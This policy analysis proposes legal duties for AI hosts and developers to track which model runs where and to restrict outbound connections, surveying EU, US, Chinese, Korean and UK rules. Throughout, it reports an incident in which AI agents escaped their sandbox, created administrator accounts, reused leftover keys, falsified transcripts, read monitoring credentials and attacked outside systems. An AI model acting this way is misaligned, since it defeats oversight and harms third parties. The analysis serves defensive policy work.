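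A shutdown procedure has to cover accounts, credentials and stored files as well as running programs, because models' access can remain after they are stopped. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model had used keys and code that earlier agents left in the package service to regain administrator access.

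Finally, responders need logs that the workload cannot alter. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. These two statements are hard to reconcile fully. A host shouldn't have to rely on an agent's transcript anyway, since it can compare the transcript with network records from a separate machine.

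The monitoring system needs the same protection. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. According to Boone, the complaint also cites an OpenAI report from October that agents in use inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Keeping the logs on a separate system therefore helps only if no workload can obtain credentials for that system.

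Each workload also needs its own identity in those logs. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one set of credentials for the package service until early July. If responders can't tell which agent misused a service, they have to choose between stopping everything and searching while the attack continues.

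## What the law already requires

OpenAI chose its new network rules and response times itself. Existing laws require parts of the same work. AI developers have to protect their weights, cloud companies have to secure their own systems, and data centres outside the US have to find out who owns their customers. But as of December 2026, none of the main laws requires a host to record which model runs in each environment.

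### Whom the rules bind

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires the provider to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The provider is the company that puts the model on the market, so the duty falls on the developer even when a cloud company owns the machines. The developer then has to pass its requirements on to the cloud company by contract.

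The explanatory passage in the European Commission's *Recital 115* extends this protection, where appropriate, to the model's whole lifecycle. Another recital exempts some models that a company uses only for internal processes, but not models with systemic risk. If the research model that carried out most of the July attack counted as a model with systemic risk, internal use alone would not have exempted it from Article 55.

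The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) divides the duty into specific measures. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it, and Meta refused. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are also hosts, but their commitments cover their own models, not their cloud customers' models.

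Hosts come under a different EU law, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets detailed requirements for cloud and data-centre companies, among others. NIS2 generally exempts small companies, and one of its recitals excludes data centres that a company runs for its own purposes. The data-centre rules therefore don't cover a developer with its own machines, unless the services it sells also make it a cloud provider.

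In the US, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York amended its law to follow California's closely. Neither law imposes duties on cloud companies for the models their customers run. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but the order can't repeal them by itself.

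The newest rule is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports. It places duties on chip exporters and on data centres abroad.

China's Cybersecurity Law covers "network operators", which include practically every host. South Korea's AI Basic Act covers companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and addresses developers and "system operators", the organizations that deploy a model on their own infrastructure.

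| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Voluntary | None of its own |
| NIS2 and Regulation 2024/2690 | Cloud and data-centre companies | In force, but enforced through national laws | For the most important companies, national law has to allow at least €10 million or 2% of turnover |
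| California, SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US remote-access rule | Chip exporters and data centres abroad | In force since 19 November 2026 | Civil: $300,000 (before inflation adjustments) or twice the value of the transaction. Criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison |
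| China, Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | In force, with higher fines since January 2026 | 10 million yuan |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI developers and service providers | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines | 30 million won |
| UK AI security code | Developers and system operators | Voluntary | None |

The penalties vary enormously. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, 3% is €600 million, while 30 million won is only about $20,000.

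### Inventories

The closest match to a register of deployments is in the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories commit to keeping a secure internal registry of all the devices and places where they store model weights, so that every copy is accounted for. They also commit to an alert whenever someone copies weights to a device the developer doesn't manage.

A list of stored weights is different from a list of deployments. If 50 deployments load a model's weights from two storage systems, the registry would list the two systems but wouldn't have to show who uses each deployment, what it is for, or what it may connect to. In July, OpenAI's responders needed to know where the research model and related models were running, and a list of storage locations would have given them only part of that information.

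The commitment's registry covers only weights that the developer hasn't released, and the developer may replace it with another measure that achieves the same purpose. The AI Office also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, so older models become exempt as open-weight models improve. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little from a model that is worse than a free one, but it makes less sense for attacks by agents, because an agent built on an exempt model can still break into other companies' systems.

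NIS2's implementing regulation requires cloud and data-centre companies to keep a complete, accurate and up-to-date inventory of their assets and to record changes traceably. The inventory must include their services and the network and information systems that support them. As with NIST's inventory control, the company chooses the level of detail and could leave out models, particularly since a customer's weights are not the host's asset. The duty fits a managed service better because the host loads the model itself.

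SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer. The law doesn't require an inventory of deployments, but the state can penalize a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. If a developer promised in its framework to keep an inventory, California's attorney general could enforce that promise, which gives developers some reason to promise less.

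China's national standard for graded cybersecurity protection, GB/T 22239, requires an asset list for more important systems, stating each asset's responsible department, importance and location. These resemble three fields in a register entry, but the standard doesn't mention models. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to file with the authorities any service they offer that can influence public opinion. An app that uses someone else's filed model has to display that model's name and filing number.

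Of the rules described here, only the Chinese filing system links a service to a particular model. But the company that offers the service makes the filing, not the host, and the filing is not a live record of the machines that run the model. The Chinese rules also don't apply to models that a company only develops or tests internally, so they would not cover a deployment like OpenAI's evaluation.

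Britain's voluntary code includes the principle "identify, track and protect your assets", according to ADMIN Magazine's *UK Releases Code of Practice for Securing AI*. The code calls for a comprehensive inventory of assets, including how they depend on and connect to each other. Such an inventory would help a system operator search for indirect paths. Because the code counts models among AI assets, it comes closer than NIS2 to calling for a list of models.

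### Network restrictions

NIS2's implementing regulation is also the strongest European rule on network connections. Hosts must block network communication that their operations don't require, and forbid or deactivate unneeded connections. They must also divide their networks into zones according to risk and separate their own systems from those of third parties.

For the host's own systems, this requirement comes close to default deny. Whether it covers a machine a customer rents is much less clear, because the test is what the host needs for its operations, and only the customer knows what its software needs. Amazon's and Google's standard firewalls still allow all outbound traffic from rented machines by default, so these companies evidently don't think the regulation requires otherwise. It is easier to argue that the requirement covers a managed service, where the host runs both the machines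 and the model.

As written, China's graded protection standard has the clearest default-deny requirement of the rules covered here. Controlled connection points at network boundaries must reject all traffic except what the access rules permit. At the third of the standard's levels, operators must also detect or restrict unauthorized connections from internal users to outside networks. Again, the standard covers networks in general, not AI workloads specifically. An operator could comply even if its allowlist included a package store with a flaw like the one in July.

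Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to hardening the interfaces that have access to unreleased weights, for example by limiting the rate of output. They also commit to using sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. A developer could use a bandwidth cap to meet the first commitment, but the Code doesn't specify how low the cap should be. It also doesn't require an allowlist.

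The Code requires the measures to stop insiders and groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. The draft Security Level 5 standard is designed for a far stronger attacker, so a developer can comply with the Code without the weight enclaves or couriers that the draft calls for.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave the choice of network controls to developers. Through the FedRAMP programme, US federal agencies generally require the cloud services they buy to follow NIST's controls, which include blocking traffic by default at managed interfaces. A host with only private customers does not have to follow them.

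### Monitoring

Several of the rules require hosts or developers to watch for intrusions. Under NIS2's implementing regulation, hosts must monitor and log activity on their systems, including relevant outbound and inbound traffic in the logs where appropriate. Monitoring must be automatic as far as feasible but can be periodic instead of continuous. Hosts must also review the logs for unusual trends and protect them from unauthorized changes.

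A cloud company that met these requirements could probably trace a victim's complaint to a customer's network address, but perhaps not to a model, because the regulation doesn't require log entries to identify the model. If a customer ran five models behind the same proxy, the host would have to ask the customer which one was responsible.

Signatories of the EU's Code commit to installing intrusion detection tools on all networks and devices and having a security team respond to alerts. This covers the developer's research network, but the tools detect signs of malicious activity, not unregistered models. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months, which would help investigators when a victim reports an attack late. TechRepublic's *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice* lists continuous log analysis among the UK code's tasks for developers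 and system operators.

South Korea requires developers of the largest models to have a risk-management system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The government set the threshold at 10^26 training operations. The law doesn't specify the technical means, so a developer could use a register of deployments but doesn't have to.

### Who the customer is

American rules for hosts mostly concern the customer's identity. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The reporting requirement was based on an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The identity checks were based on a separate order from 2021, but the department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule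 on either requirement.

California's legislature went further in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. They would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down the machines the customer was using to train or run such models. SB 53, passed a year later, contains none of these duties.

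Export law didn't fill the gap until November 2026. The Commerce Department had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. As Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains, a data centre could therefore rent chips to customers in countries where exporting the same chips would have needed a licence.

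The new rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies if the party making the transaction has "knowledge" that the chips will be used this way. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable, so a host can't protect itself by deliberately not asking.

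The rule covers data centres "wherever located", and whether it applies depends on where the customer or its parent is based. A data centre in Norway that rents chips to a Chinese company's German subsidiary is therefore covered if it provides enough computing power. The department's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), also describes the target as data centres in third countries. One press account, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), instead places the data centres in the embargoed countries themselves, which contradicts the rule's text.

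From the text, a data centre abroad has to establish:

1. where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries;
2. whether the customer passes its access on to somebody else, because the rule covers indirect access too;
3. how much computing power it provides to such companies;
4. whether the workload is a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, if the data centre wants to use the exemption for these systems.

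Only the fourth point concerns what the customer runs, and it requires the data centre to know the type of application, not the model or version. A data centre that can't look inside a customer's machines would presumably rely on a written declaration and compare it with outward signs such as chip use.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. A B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 are enough. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among several buildings.

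It is less clear how to count several customers. Suppose one Chinese-owned customer rents 200 B200s and another rents 150. Their scores of 7.2 million and 5.4 million are each below the threshold, but the combined 12.6 million is above it. The preamble refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes a total for "companies" and suggests that operators ask the department to clarify how to calculate it. Until the department does, a cautious operator would count all such customers together.

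The threshold makes the rule nearly useless for finding stolen models. A thief can run a terabyte of weights on one machine with eight B200s, and that machine scores 288,000, or 2.4% of the threshold. The rule was written to keep Chinese companies from training and running advanced models on a large scale, and a high threshold is reasonable for that purpose.

The operator also has to keep its information up to date. A data centre that starts providing significant computing power to a covered company after receiving its chips needs a licence for the change of use. This could happen without a new customer, for example if a Chinese company buys an existing customer. Data centres that served such companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Johnson applies this deadline to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but the rule's text applies it to data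 centres. Data centres that miss the deadline face future export restrictions, which could be worse than a fine for a company that depends on new Nvidia chips.

The rule does not seem to cover data centres inside the US, because it applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. An American host could apparently rent 1,000 chips that stay in Texas to a Chinese company without this licence, although other export rules may still apply.

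Two earlier measures from 2026 also focus on customers. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that where a buyer's parent company is headquartered matters for chip sales, even when the buyer is elsewhere. A January rule in the Federal Register allows some chip exports to China if the recipient screens remote users and keeps out unauthorized ones. The recipient could be a Chinese cloud company, so the US would depend on that company to screen users properly.

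The November rule also removed an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* had added in January 2025. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the framework. Federal export rules for AI now focus much more on who uses the chips than on where the weights are.

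### Incident reports

After a theft or an attack, someone has to work out which model was involved, and several rules set deadlines for reporting the incident. Signatories of the EU's Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The Code expressly counts theft of weights, models copying themselves out, and cyberattacks as such breaches. The deadline is two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

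The initial report must identify the model and the chain of events as far as the developer knows them. A developer with a register could take much of this from the deployment's entry. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. Its investigators found another running version of the research model four days after that deadline. The Code allows for such later findings by requiring updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

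NIS2 requires hosts to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. For a cloud company, an incident can be significant if a suspected attacker compromises the confidentiality of data connected with its service. This probably includes the theft of a customer's model weights from the host's systems.

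NIS2 concerns harm to the host's own services. If a customer's agent uses rented machines to attack a hospital, the attack is an incident for the hospital but may not be one for the host, whose service is working normally. The host may know more than anyone else about where the attack came from, but NIS2 does not clearly require it to report the attack.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It defines reportable incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer might never have to report a theft that hurts nobody.

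As far as is known, the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. It could still qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute each of these conditions, and California's November lawsuit relies on other laws.

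Large developers also have to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A state official might learn from these summaries that a developer tests dangerous models internally, but not where the models run. The RAISE Act largely follows SB 53 but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

China has the shortest reporting deadline. Under national rules in force since November 2025, network operators have four hours to report relatively serious incidents, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. A host that needs a day to match a network address to a deployment would have to send its first report without knowing which model was involved.

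### Bills that could change this

The Remote Access Security Act, which the US House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips even when no chip moves. This could bring data centres inside the US under similar customer checks. The bill doesn't appear to have become law, and the November rule may make it seem less urgent. Like all bills from the current Congress, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

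The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. A host could use the same mechanism to check the hardware field of a register, but not to find out which model a chip was running. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would apply to developers of the most advanced models, who would have to submit them to a federal testing programme before deployment or face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

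Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, matters more for hosts because it would extend existing cybersecurity duties to data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt. Unlike NIS2, it would also cover data centres of at least 10 megawatts that a company runs for its own use. Fines for serious violations could reach £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The bill itself doesn't require an inventory of models, but most of its duties depend on further regulations, which could in principle require one.

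### The rules and the two duties

A company that is both a developer and a cloud host may have to follow several of these rules at once. It could then have a list of places that store its weights, a list of its machines and a list of its customers' owners. A register of deployments would connect these lists, but no rule requires the company to connect them.

| Rule | Knowing which model runs where | Restricting outbound connections |
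|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not specified | Not specified beyond adequate cybersecurity |
| EU Code of Practice | Partly: developers list where they store unreleased weights | Partly: output limits and sandboxes, but no allowlist |
| NIS2 and Regulation 2024/2690 | No: hosts list systems and services, not necessarily models | Largely for the host's own systems, doubtful for rented machines |
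| California, SB 53 | No, unless the developer promises it in its framework | No, unless the developer promises it in its framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California |
| US remote-access rule | No: data centres check customers' ownership and computing power | No |
| China, Cybersecurity Law and graded protection standard | No: operators list assets, not necessarily models | Yes at network boundaries, but not specific to AI |
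| China, generative AI rules | Partly: public services file or name their model, but not where it runs | No |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No | No |
| UK AI security code | Partly, but voluntary | General advice on secure infrastructure, voluntary |

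## How a monitoring duty on hosts could be written

Lawmakers who want hosts to know which model runs where would have to write most of the duty themselves. They can borrow from three published proposals, but these focus more on who the customer is than on which model the customer runs.

### Three proposals

Heim and colleagues would give hosts four roles. As a securer, a host protects models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it keeps high-level information, such as how much computing power each customer uses. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and some properties of their workloads. As an enforcer, it refuses access to customers who break the rules, and it could disable an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. The researchers compare this to aviation, where airlines must keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes deny boarding.

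In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) work out the identity checks. The idea comes from banks, which gather information about who is using their services and why, to reduce financial crime (BlueDot Impact). Egan and Heim would apply the checks to customers who use more than a set amount of computing. They also want hosts to confirm that a customer is a real legal entity, so that a runaway AI agent can't rent machines to copy itself. Their scheme covers training models, and they leave large-scale use for later work.

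Microsoft has supported customer checks since at least 2023, when its president told a US Senate committee that AI developers should have to know their customer, their cloud and their content (Smith, 2023). On 8 December 2026, Smith called for cloud companies to vet customers who build AI applications and to flag suspicious activity (The Jerusalem Post, *Microsoft head urges Congress to mandate US AI safety testing laws*). Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) adds that providers should find out who ultimately controls the access. The checks would also cover intermediaries and continue after a customer gets access (KBY Technologies, *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*). Smith wants a law in the first half of 2027, but AI bills would probably face a presidential veto, according to press reports cited by KBY Technologies.

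| Proposal | What the host records | What it reports | Whom or what it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and colleagues | Customers' identities and computing use | Whatever the law requires, such as very large training runs | Customers without a required licence, and models that break the rules |
| Egan and Heim | The same, for customers above a computing threshold | Customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government | Customers the government considers a concern |
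| Microsoft | Customers and their ultimate owners, for frontier-scale computing or high-risk capabilities | Suspicious activity and critical incidents | Depends on limits that governments would set |

Microsoft's proposal comes closest to a register of deployments. It would give every AI agent its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and permissions limited to its task, and controls outside the model would enforce those permissions. These details are some of the fields a register needs, but they describe agents, so a copy of the weights that no agent is using could go unrecorded.

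### Which hosts and models to cover

Egan and Heim would set their threshold in total computing operations. Hosts already bill by the chip-hour, and they can convert chip-hours into operations. A customer performing 10^26 operations in 90 days needs about 13,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, and very few customers rent that many. But the customer could train for 30 days at each of three hosts, and each host would see only a third of the run. Egan and Heim therefore want hosts to cooperate with each other and with the government.

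The threshold also has to change as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 10^25 in 2029. Egan and Heim want the government to reassess the threshold periodically.

A threshold based on training compute works badly for a duty that also covers finished models, because a host that receives a weights file can't tell how much compute went into training the model.

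Lawmakers could instead define the covered models by capability, for example the ability to break into well-defended systems without human help. This is much closer to the harm they want to prevent. But someone has to test each model, and the result depends on the tools the testers give the model and can change after fine-tuning. A host can't test every file its customers upload, so the developer could test the model and attach the result to the signed weights.

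The number of chips is the easiest measure to check because the host has purchase records. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the November export rule uses a threshold of 12 million units of processing performance, or about 330 Nvidia B200 chips. But a chip count gives no information about the models, and a low threshold would cover many hosts that only render films or forecast the weather.

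The duty could sensibly use the number of chips to decide which hosts must keep a register, and the model's capability to decide which deployments need strict network rules. Most hosts would then only have to keep the register, which costs less than applying the network rules.

### Who answers for each control

Making the developer responsible for everything would put the duty on the party that knows the model and can pass requirements on by contract. But a small developer has little power to dictate terms to Amazon. Making the host responsible for everything would give regulators fewer companies to supervise, but a cloud company often can't see what its customers run.

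Shared responsibility is risky too, because each party may assume that the other has done the work. Zorz (2026), in *Microsoft's AI safety framework treats AI agents as insider risks*, cites Canadian government guidance that names a misconfigured sandbox as the primary cause of seven of eight documented containment incidents. Anthropic's evaluations had internet access because the company and its testing partner had misunderstood each other. A law could therefore make one party answer for each control:

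| Control | Who answers for it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and ancestry of the weights | The developer, or whoever last changed them | It knows how the file came about |
| Register entry and allowlist | Whoever installs the model | It knows what is running and which connections the software needs |
| Enforcing the allowlist and bandwidth cap | The host | It controls the network outside the workload |
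| Emergency disconnection | The host | It can act even if someone has taken over the workload |

Responsibility for reporting incidents is harder to assign. Under Microsoft's plan, according to Zorz, the company that deploys a model would generally report a critical incident, even if another company developed the model. The deploying company may know little about what happened, while the host has the network logs and the developer understands the model. The law could leave the report to the deploying company but require the host and developer to tell it what they find. If the deploying company is itself the suspect, the host should report directly.

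### Where the records stay

A regulator with a live copy of every register could search all hosts at once. It could add up the parts of a training run that a customer had split among three hosts, or find every descendant of a model with a newly discovered backdoor. It could also notice if a host deleted an embarrassing entry.

Alternatively, each host could keep its own register, which the regulator could inspect and query instead of collecting the records. For example, the regulator could send every host the hash of a stolen model and ask for a reply within a day. This is slower and depends on honest answers, but it exposes much less information about customers. Egan and Heim similarly want hosts to keep most records and report only high-risk customers. Host-held registers seem the better default for routine entries, with hosts reporting unexplained deployments and serious incidents to the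 regulator.

### Fixed controls or required results

A rule can require a specific control, such as default deny, or a result, such as "no unauthorized copy of the weights may leave". An inspector can easily check for a specific control, but a host can comply with a default-deny rule and still leave an indirect path open, like the one at OpenAI.

A duty to achieve specified results lets the host choose its methods and replace outdated ones. But thefts and escapes are rare, and some go unnoticed, so a year without a known theft is weak evidence of good security. Lawmakers can address this by requiring results that an inspector can measure at any time, such as the share of planted test deployments the host finds.

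A few fixed minimums are still worthwhile where the alternative has failed in practice. Zorz reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took forbidden actions because their limits were only in the written task and the network didn't enforce them. A law could reasonably specify that instructions to a model never count as a network restriction.

### What to report, and how quickly

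Microsoft wants the government to receive a first notice within 72 hours after a company confirms a critical incident. According to Zorz, its list of such incidents consists of stolen or extracted weights, containment failures with consequences for national security, and safeguard failures that substantially cause significant harm to a third party. A company would send one report to a single office instead of filing separately with regulators for AI, cybersecurity, privacy and its own sector.

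Counting the deadline from confirmation prevents hasty reports, but it gives companies a reason to investigate slowly. OpenAI staff first saw agents with unauthorized internet access in late May, and on 20 July the company linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. If that link counted as confirmation, the report would have been due on 23 July, about eight weeks after staff first saw the unauthorized access. That access alone might not have been reportable under Microsoft's list, since nobody had yet shown harm or a threat to national security. Microsoft would leave near misses to a separate system of protected information sharing.

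Starting the clock at the first alert would create the opposite problem. US banks have had to report suspicious transactions for decades, generally within 30 days, and they and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group that wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 banks and found that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. A median of 4% of those reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. That figure understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank, but it suggests that most reports go no further.

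The economist Előd Takáts has argued that high fines for failing to report a crime lead banks to protect themselves by reporting almost everything, which makes the important reports harder to find. The same could easily happen with hosts. Suppose a report costs a host $500 to prepare, and failing to report a real theft costs it $1 million. The host then saves money on average by reporting any alert with more than a 0.05% chance of being a theft (500 ÷ 1,000,000). Detectors of hidden models already produce many false alarms, and the regulator would receive nearly all of them.

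A better trigger is an observable failure that remains after a short investigation, such as a running model that the host still can't explain after 24 hours. The host could then file a brief notice, followed by a full report.

A bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a report. This part of the bank rules would suit hosts badly, because the easiest way for a host to identify an unknown workload is to ask the customer about it. The law should let the host ask first, and require secrecy only if the regulator requests it.

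### Audits and surprise tests

Ordinary audits check whether a host has written rules, signed logs and attestation records. They help find missing procedures, but staff can prepare for them, and a register can look complete even when it omits deployments that nobody recorded. Heim and colleagues criticized the 2023 US executive order on AI and the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, for lacking practical checks such as random inspections.

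In a surprise test, an independent tester plants unregistered deployments for the host to find. Suppose the law requires hosts to find at least 95% of them. Finding all 60 planted deployments would be good evidence that a host meets this standard, because a host that finds only 95% on average would find all 60 about 5% of the time. But requiring a perfect score would be harsh on good hosts, because one that finds 99% on average would still miss at least one about 45% of the time.

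A larger test is fairer. If the tester starts 200 deployments and allows five misses, a host with a true rate of 95% passes about 6% of the time, and one with a true rate of 98% passes about 79% of the time. The second host would still fail about 21% of the time, so it should get a retest before anyone fines it.

Testers should also try to make forbidden connections from a few environments. They need the host's permission to test during a set period but shouldn't announce the exact day. If the host chooses and pays the tester, the tester has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator could assign testers from an approved list. Egan and Heim propose building the necessary expertise in the US Commerce Department. According to KBY Technologies, Smith accepts that agencies may lack skilled staff, move slowly and become too close to the companies they oversee. He proposes more public funding, objective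 regulators and review by courts.

### Penalties and protection for honest reports

A fine that is the same whether or not a host reports its own failure discourages reporting. Suppose the fine is 1% of revenue and the regulator has a 30% chance of discovering an unreported failure. A host that conceals the failure would then pay 0.3% of revenue on average, while a host that reports it would pay 1%.

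The law can reverse this by reducing the fine to 0.25% for prompt reports and raising it to 4% for concealment. Reporting then costs less on average than concealment whenever the chance of discovery is above 0.25 ÷ 4, or about 6%. Surprise tests and rewards for whistleblowers can help keep the chance above that level. Regulators can't rely on victims to detect break-ins, since at least two of the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed.

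To prevent over-reporting, the regulator should fine hosts for failing to monitor or for hiding what they found, not for honestly misjudging an alert. A host that disconnects a customer by mistake also needs protection from lawsuits if it followed the procedure and restored the connection promptly.

In the US, hosts also need clearer permission to report, because the Stored Communications Act limits what they can disclose. Two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 to let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill would help hosts that want to report misuse but wouldn't require any host to monitor for it.

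### A sample duty

The following draft combines these choices. A "high-risk model" is one that its developer or a government tester has found able to break into well-defended systems without human help.

1. The duty applies to any organization whose AI chips have a combined score of 12 million units or more, including chips for its own use. It also applies to any smaller host that holds unreleased weights of a high-risk model.
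2. Whoever installs a model enters it in the host's register before it starts. Customers who rent fewer than eight chips can make one declaration for their whole account.
3. The host logs every start and stop on its AI chips and also scans at random times, on average once an hour. Each month, it has to account for at least 99% of the hours its chips were in use. No group of eight or more chips may stay unexplained for longer than 24 hours.
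4. If the host finds a deployment without an entry, it has 24 hours to explain it. If it can't, it cuts the deployment's outbound connections immediately and reports it to the regulator within another 24 hours.
5. A high-risk model may connect only to destinations on an allowlist. If it gets through to any other system, the host cuts all its outbound connections within 60 minutes of the first alert, unless someone shows that the alert is false.
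6. The host notifies the owner of any outside system that the model entered within 24 hours of identifying the owner.
7. Each year, an independent tester starts 200 unregistered deployments, and the host has to find at least 195 of them within a day. Hosts with fewer than 1,000 chips get 20 tests and may miss one.
8. The host keeps its register for two years and sends the regulator a hash of it every day.

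If a host can't see what is running on a cloud machine, it can account for a chip with a customer's declaration that is consistent with what the host can observe from outside, such as power use.

The 60-minute limit in the fifth rule matches the limits OpenAI set itself after the July incident, so at least one large developer considers it feasible. The rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June, when agents had reached other parts of OpenAI's network, because on-call staff would have had to disconnect them even if they thought the activity was part of the test.

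Under the 99% in the third rule, a host with 10,000 busy chips could leave 100 of them unexplained all month, enough to run 12 stolen models of a terabyte each. The draft therefore also limits unexplained groups of eight chips. A thief could still avoid that limit by compressing a one-terabyte model to 250 GB, which fits on two B200s.

### The duty at a large and a small host

A hypothetical cloud company has 500,000 AI chips: 200,000 in its managed service and internal research, 250,000 in rented virtual machines and 50,000 in bare machines.

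The first group is the easiest, since the company installs the models itself. The amount of checking is large but manageable. If the company starts 100,000 workloads a day across all its parts and 0.1% don't match the register, staff have 100 cases a day to resolve. At half an hour each, that takes about nine full-time employees. If one case a day remains unexplained and the company reports only those cases, the regulator gets 365 reports a year from it. The regulator would get 36,500 if the company had to report every mismatch.

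The rented machines are much harder to monitor. A tester who declared a different model of the same size would probably go undetected, so the company would fail the seventh rule through no fault of its own. The surprise tests would therefore have to cover only managed and internal deployments, plus chips in use without any declaration. On bare machines, the customer can also switch off or falsify the start and stop records, leaving the company with only measurements taken from outside the machine.

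Disconnecting customers could also disrupt essential services. If a hospital's software supplier doesn't answer questions over a holiday weekend, the fourth rule would require the host to cut the supplier's outbound connections after 24 hours. The model could still answer incoming requests, except those that require an outside database. A revised rule could let the regulator extend the deadline for registered essential services.

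The small host has 512 B200s in 64 machines, 40 customers and 12 employees. It probably knows every customer by name and could keep the register with simple software. Its 20 surprise tests would give weaker evidence, though, because even if it found all 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 86%.

The 60-minute limit is the smaller host's biggest problem, because meeting it requires someone on duty at all hours. That takes about five employees, who would cost $750,000 a year at $150,000 each. If the host rents out 70% of its chips at $3 an hour, its revenue is about $9.4 million, so this staffing would take 8% of it. On the same assumptions, the large company has revenue of about $9.2 billion and would spend less than 0.1% of it even with ten times as many people on duty.

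The small host can avoid most of this cost by refusing high-risk models, since the 60-minute limit applies only to them. Or it could disconnect them automatically at night and have staff review the case in the morning. That would be acceptable for internal tests, but a customer with users in other time zones would probably choose another host.

### Cost and the advantage to large firms

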